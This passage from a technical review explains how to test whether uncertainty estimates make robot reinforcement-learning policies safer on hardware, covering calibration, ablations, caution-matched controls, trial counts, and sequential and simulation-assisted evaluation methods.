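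Engineers can test a method that outputs intervals by measuring its coverage on hardware, which is the fraction of runs in which the true values stay inside the intervals throughout. If coverage is 90%, about 90 of 100 independent runs should pass, with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 80 would be strong evidence that coverage is lower. Errors within a run tend to occur together, so the engineer has to count runs instead of time steps. Each condition also needs its own count, because good average coverage can hide failures in one condition, such as wet tile.

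For a method that predicts risk, the expected calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Shithil and Liu measured it for SEVI on a real robot arm and found 0.07 in familiar surroundings and 0.09 in changed ones.

SPiDR's disagreement v is not a probability, so it can't be checked against an observed frequency. The closest test is to compare the robot's next state with the simulator's prediction at every step and see whether the error is larger where v is larger. Large errors at low values of v would refute the claim that v shows where the simulator is wrong. As and colleagues compared v with the cost gap between two simulators, but not with errors on a robot.

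### Warnings that come early enough

A run-time filter must detect a coming violation early enough for the backup policy to act. If a robot takes 0.4 seconds to plant its feet and stop, a warning 0.1 seconds before a slip comes too late. The relevant measurement is the time from when the uncertainty crosses its threshold to when the violation occurs.

The engineer also has to check that the uncertainty is unusually high just before a violation. One way is to pair the last second before each violation with a second from a violation-free run at the same speed, and count how often the uncertainty is higher before the violation. A result near 50% would refute the claim. The speeds should match because uncertainty and violations may both increase with speed, and the uncertainty could then pass an unmatched test even if it predicted violations no better than speed alone.

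SEVI's experiments include a related measure, normalised detection time, which is presumably the share of a run that has passed when the alarm goes off. On the USB task it was 0.26 for SEVI and 0.37 for an ensemble. But it measures time from the start of the run rather than time before the violation, so an alarm that went off at the start of every run would get the best possible score.

To illustrate SPiDR, As and colleagues show a run of a four-legged robot in which the uncertainty estimate v spikes while the robot is stumbling or flipping over. That would be too late for a filter, but it is less of a problem for a training penalty, because reinforcement learning also penalizes the actions that led to a bad state. SPiDR could therefore work even if its estimate gave no advance warning.

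### Two features, four combinations

To test whether acting on the uncertainty estimate helps, an engineer can train policies with both the estimate and the safety constraint, with each alone, and with neither. Without the constraint, the estimate can reduce the reward instead of raising the cost. Everything else stays the same, including the simulators, the learning algorithm and the amount of training.

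SEVI's experiments include all four combinations, with the threshold on predicted risk as the constraint. The table sums the average number of unsafe events per training run across the two simulated tasks and the USB task. The total for uncertainty alone is calculated from the reported 31.1% difference between the uncertainty gate and the combined gate.

| | Uncertainty threshold off | Uncertainty threshold on |
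|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold off | 776 | about 695 |
| Risk threshold on | 626 | 479 |

The uncertainty threshold removed about 10% of the events on its own and 23% when the risk threshold was also on. The two thresholds therefore worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Almost all of these events occurred in the simulated tasks, though, and none of the tests involved transfer from a simulator to a robot.

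A disappointing result can mean that the estimate isn't useful or that there were too few trials to tell. To distinguish the two, the engineer should state before the experiment the smallest reduction worth having, perhaps a third. If the confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below a third, the experiment refutes the claim that the estimate is useful. If the interval runs from no reduction to a reduction of two thirds, there were too few trials.

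### Separating information from caution

Most of the evidence for SPiDR comes from comparing it with ordinary domain randomization, which can't separate the two. SPiDR adds λv to the cost at every step, so a policy that meets the budget d satisfies

$$C(\pi)\le d-P(\pi),\qquad P(\pi)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t v(s_t,a_t)$$

where C is the average simulated cost and P is the total penalty. With ordinary domain randomization, P is zero. SPiDR therefore changes two things at once. It leaves less of the budget for simulated violations, and it charges more in some states than in others. Only the second change uses information about where the simulators disagree.

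Suppose the budget is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty averages 0.004 per step. The discounted penalties then add up to 0.4, so the policy's simulated cost can be at most 0.6. Almost any policy with a simulated cost of 0.6 will probably do better on the robot than one with a cost of 1, however it achieves the reduction.

The missing control is a policy that matches the SPiDR policy's task performance but is trained without the uncertainty estimate and under a tighter budget. Lowering the budget to 0.6 isn't enough, because training then searches for the highest-reward policy among all those with a simulated cost of at most 0.6. The SPiDR policy is one of them, so the control should earn at least as much reward and may be less cautious. The engineer therefore keeps tightening the budget, perhaps to 0.5, until the rewards are equal.

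If training works well, the control then has the lowest simulated cost of any policy with that reward, so in the simulator it is at least as good as the SPiDR policy on both reward and cost. If the SPiDR policy still violates the limit less often on the robot, its cost must have increased less between simulation and reality, and general caution can't explain that. A speed penalty might still explain it, so a second control with a speed penalty and the same reward is worth adding.

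Suppose the ordinary constrained policy breaks the limit in 200 of 1,000 runs and the SPiDR policy breaks it in 80. If the matched control breaks it in 85, added caution alone accounts for almost all of the improvement. If the control breaks it in 180, most of the improvement comes from where the caution is applied.

Policies that earn equal rewards in simulation may not do so on hardware, as happened with the race-car policies that overshot the goal. It is more reliable to train controls under several budgets, plot their violations against their task performance on the robot, and read off the controls' violations at the SPiDR policy's level of performance.

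When As and colleagues tightened the budget on the race car, they did not match the policies on task performance. They argue that a uniform penalty is too pessimistic where the simulator is accurate, so a policy would give up performance where it was already safe. This is plausible, and a control matched on task performance would test it directly.

An engineer can compare a run-time filter that uses uncertainty with one that ignores it but has a stricter risk threshold, set so that both override the policy equally often. The closest existing test is UNISafe's simulated block task, where a filter based on predicted noise intervened about as often as UNISafe did. UNISafe's failure rate was five percentage points lower, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which is probably not due to chance.

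### How many trials are enough?

If a policy violates its limit in a share p of independent trials, the probability of n trials without a violation is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a violation | Highest violation rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
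| 299 | 1% |

Each SPiDR policy had ten trials on the Go1. Even with no violations, ten trials would be compatible with a violation rate of one in four. A single violation greatly increases the number of trials needed, to 93 to bound the rate at 5% and 473 to bound it at 1%.

Comparing two policies usually takes more trials than bounding one. An engineer needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 10% to 5% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% takes about 80 trials of each.

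The comparison is worth running in difficult conditions, such as on wet tile with an overhead tether, because violations are frequent there. But an estimate that helps on wet tile may make no difference on an ordinary floor, or may make the robot needlessly slow there.

The formula also assumes independent trials under constant conditions. Aljalbout and colleagues list battery voltage, temperature and wear among the things that change as a robot operates. If an engineer tests one policy all morning and the other all afternoon, the second policy runs on a warmer robot, which can skew the comparison. Running the trials of both policies in random order avoids this.

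### Testing a training method

Hundreds of trials of one policy can characterize that policy well, but they provide little evidence about the method that produced it. Training involves random starting weights and random simulated experience, so two runs of the same program can produce policies with very different violation rates.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a policy that never violates the limit, and the other half produce one that does so in 20% of its trials. The method's average rate is 10%. An engineer who trains one policy and tests it 100 times will measure a rate near 0% or near 20%, and further trials will only make the misleading answer more precise. With m policies and k trials of each, the standard error of the estimated average is

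$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}$$

where σ_b² is the variance between policies, here 0.01, and σ_w² is the average variance between trials of one policy, here 0.08. With 100 trials in total, the standard error is 10.4 percentage points for one policy, 4.2 for ten policies with ten trials each, and 3.0 for 100 policies with one trial each.

Methods that train entirely in simulation can more easily train a new policy for every hardware trial. A SPiDR policy for the Go1 takes about an hour to train on a single graphics card, while a SEVI policy takes three hours of training on the robot.

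*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) shows that large tests of training methods are also possible on hardware. The study used more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a Go1 and a race car to find which choices let a simulation-trained policy keep improving on the real machine. It measured reward instead of safety violations, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

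Three seeds per method is close to the minimum for a meaningful comparison. If two methods are equally good, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the first will beat all three runs of the second. With five seeds each, the number As and colleagues used for SPiDR, the chance is 1 in 252.

### Stopping a comparison early

An engineer can run fewer trials by stopping once the result is clear, but as with Dejavu, this requires a test that stays valid when the results are checked repeatedly. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* It compares the success rates of two policies and allows a check after every round.

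The engineer first chooses a false-positive rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials, such as 200 per policy. STEP divides the 5% equally over the 200 rounds. After each round, it decides whether to stop using only the number of successes each policy has had so far. A program works out before the first trial which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each round. It includes as many pairs as possible while keeping the chance of a false positive within the part of the 5% allotted up to that round, whatever success rate two equally good policies might have.

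In one hardware experiment, two towel-folding policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another comparison, two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials of each.

Snyder and colleagues report that their sequential test, STEP, needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. Their most relevant result for safety may be from a simulated block-stacking task, where the two policies had success rates of 0% and 3%, as low as violation rates often are. With a false-positive rate of 1%, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy to tell them apart, while two earlier tests needed 329 and 417.

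STEP assumes that each trial either succeeds or fails and that trials are independent draws from fixed conditions. Conditions would not be fixed if, for example, the floor dried during the experiment. The test shows only which policy is better, not by how much, so the better policy may still exceed its safety limit. To compare training methods rather than two particular policies, the engineer would need a newly trained policy for each trial.

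### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real ones, even if the simulator is biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim. They run n trials on the robot, repeat each of them in a matching simulated scene, and run N more scenes in simulation only. With Y as a real score and F as a simulated one, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

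$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)+\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}F_i$$

Suppose a policy breaks its limit in 4% of all simulated runs. In 60 paired trials, it breaks the limit six times on the robot (10%) and three times in simulation (5%). The estimated rate on the robot is then 4% plus the difference of 5 percentage points, or 9%.

The simulator's bias cancels on average, but the extra simulations make the estimate more precise only if the differences between real and simulated scores, Y − F, vary less than the real scores. If the real and simulated scores have the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

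Badithela and colleagues tested policies on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. By their measure, hardware tests alone would have needed over 25% more effort, which they call a saving of over 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they tested that policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing.

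These savings still leave a lot of hardware work. For the first policy, each real score was an average over five attempts, so 60 scores took 300 attempts.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are bounded and that all the scenes are independent draws from one distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they took the extra simulated objects from a public library instead of modeling more real objects.

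Those experiments measured task success, and safety violations would probably be harder to predict. If the simulator doesn't model water, it predicts no slips on wet tile, and extra simulations add no information about them. The interval remains valid because the paired trials correct the simulator, but the engineer has to rely on the real runs alone. A continuous score, such as the smallest distance to a joint limit during the run, might correlate better between simulation and hardware than a record of whether a violation occurred.

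### Decisions to make before the first trial

The engineer should write down the test conditions before training, including the surfaces, payloads, speeds and number of runs for each. At least one condition should include something the simulator leaves out, such as wet tile. If every condition lies within the range randomized in simulation, the experiment tests only how well the policy handles variations it was trained on.

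Thresholds and penalty weights should also stay fixed once testing starts. Suppose an engineer tries four settings for ten runs each, and every setting has a true violation rate of 10% per run. The chance that at least one setting completes its ten runs without a violation is 82%. That setting would look safer than the others, although it isn't. The engineer may use these runs to choose a setting, but needs new runs to test it.

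In SPiDR, As and colleagues tune the penalty weight on the real system, so the runs used to choose it can't also serve as an independent test. Shithil and Liu used separate recorded runs to fix SEVI's thresholds before online training began.

Reports should include every intervention, whether a filter, a backup policy or a person made it. A robot that halts at the start of every run has no violations, so a halt must count against task performance. Experimenters should write down in advance whether it counts as a violation when a person presses the emergency stop because a fall looks imminent.

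Comparisons of unsafe events also depend on how many attempts each method makes. SEVI's unsafe-event counts are totals for three-hour sessions. Near the end of one session, an attempt took 7.6 seconds with SEVI and 11.4 seconds with a filter using a point-estimate critic. SEVI was probably making more attempts per hour by then, so the rate per attempt might show a larger advantage than the totals do.

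### The cases compared

Two cases in the table, the spacecraft experiment and SEVI, measured calibration directly on real data, but the spacecraft experiment had no controller and SEVI learned its task on the robot. None of the hardware experiments included a control matched on task performance. The SPiDR and UNISafe experiments came closest to controlling for caution.

| Case | Hardware | Real trials | Comparison without the uncertainty estimate | Calibration measured on real data | Control matched for caution |
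|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft pose sets | Photographs of a mock-up, no controller | 9,531 images | No, only the calibration images changed | Yes | No |
| SPiDR | Race car and Go1 | 5 per policy on the car, 10 on the Go1 | Yes | No, only between simulators | Partly: tighter budgets on the car, performance not matched |
| Simulation-gap functions | None | None | No, compared with an earlier gap function | No | No |
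| Bayesian controller fusion | Wheeled robot and arm | Apparently one drive per route, probably at least 56 reaches per controller | No, compared with each controller alone | No | No |
| UNISafe | Arm playing Jenga | 50 replays per filter | Yes | Partly: 30 real runs set the threshold | Partly: similar intervention rate in simulation, stricter comparison filter on hardware |
| SEVI | Arm inserting a USB connector | Three 3-hour sessions and 150 test attempts per method | Yes | Yes | No |
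| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Four-legged robot | 30 per method | No, the shield has no uncertainty estimate | Partly: 30 runs compared with the guaranteed rates | No |
| SafeAPT | Arm hitting a puck | Up to 120 | Partly: the comparison also lost the correction from real data | No | No |
| Dejavu | None | None | No | No | No |
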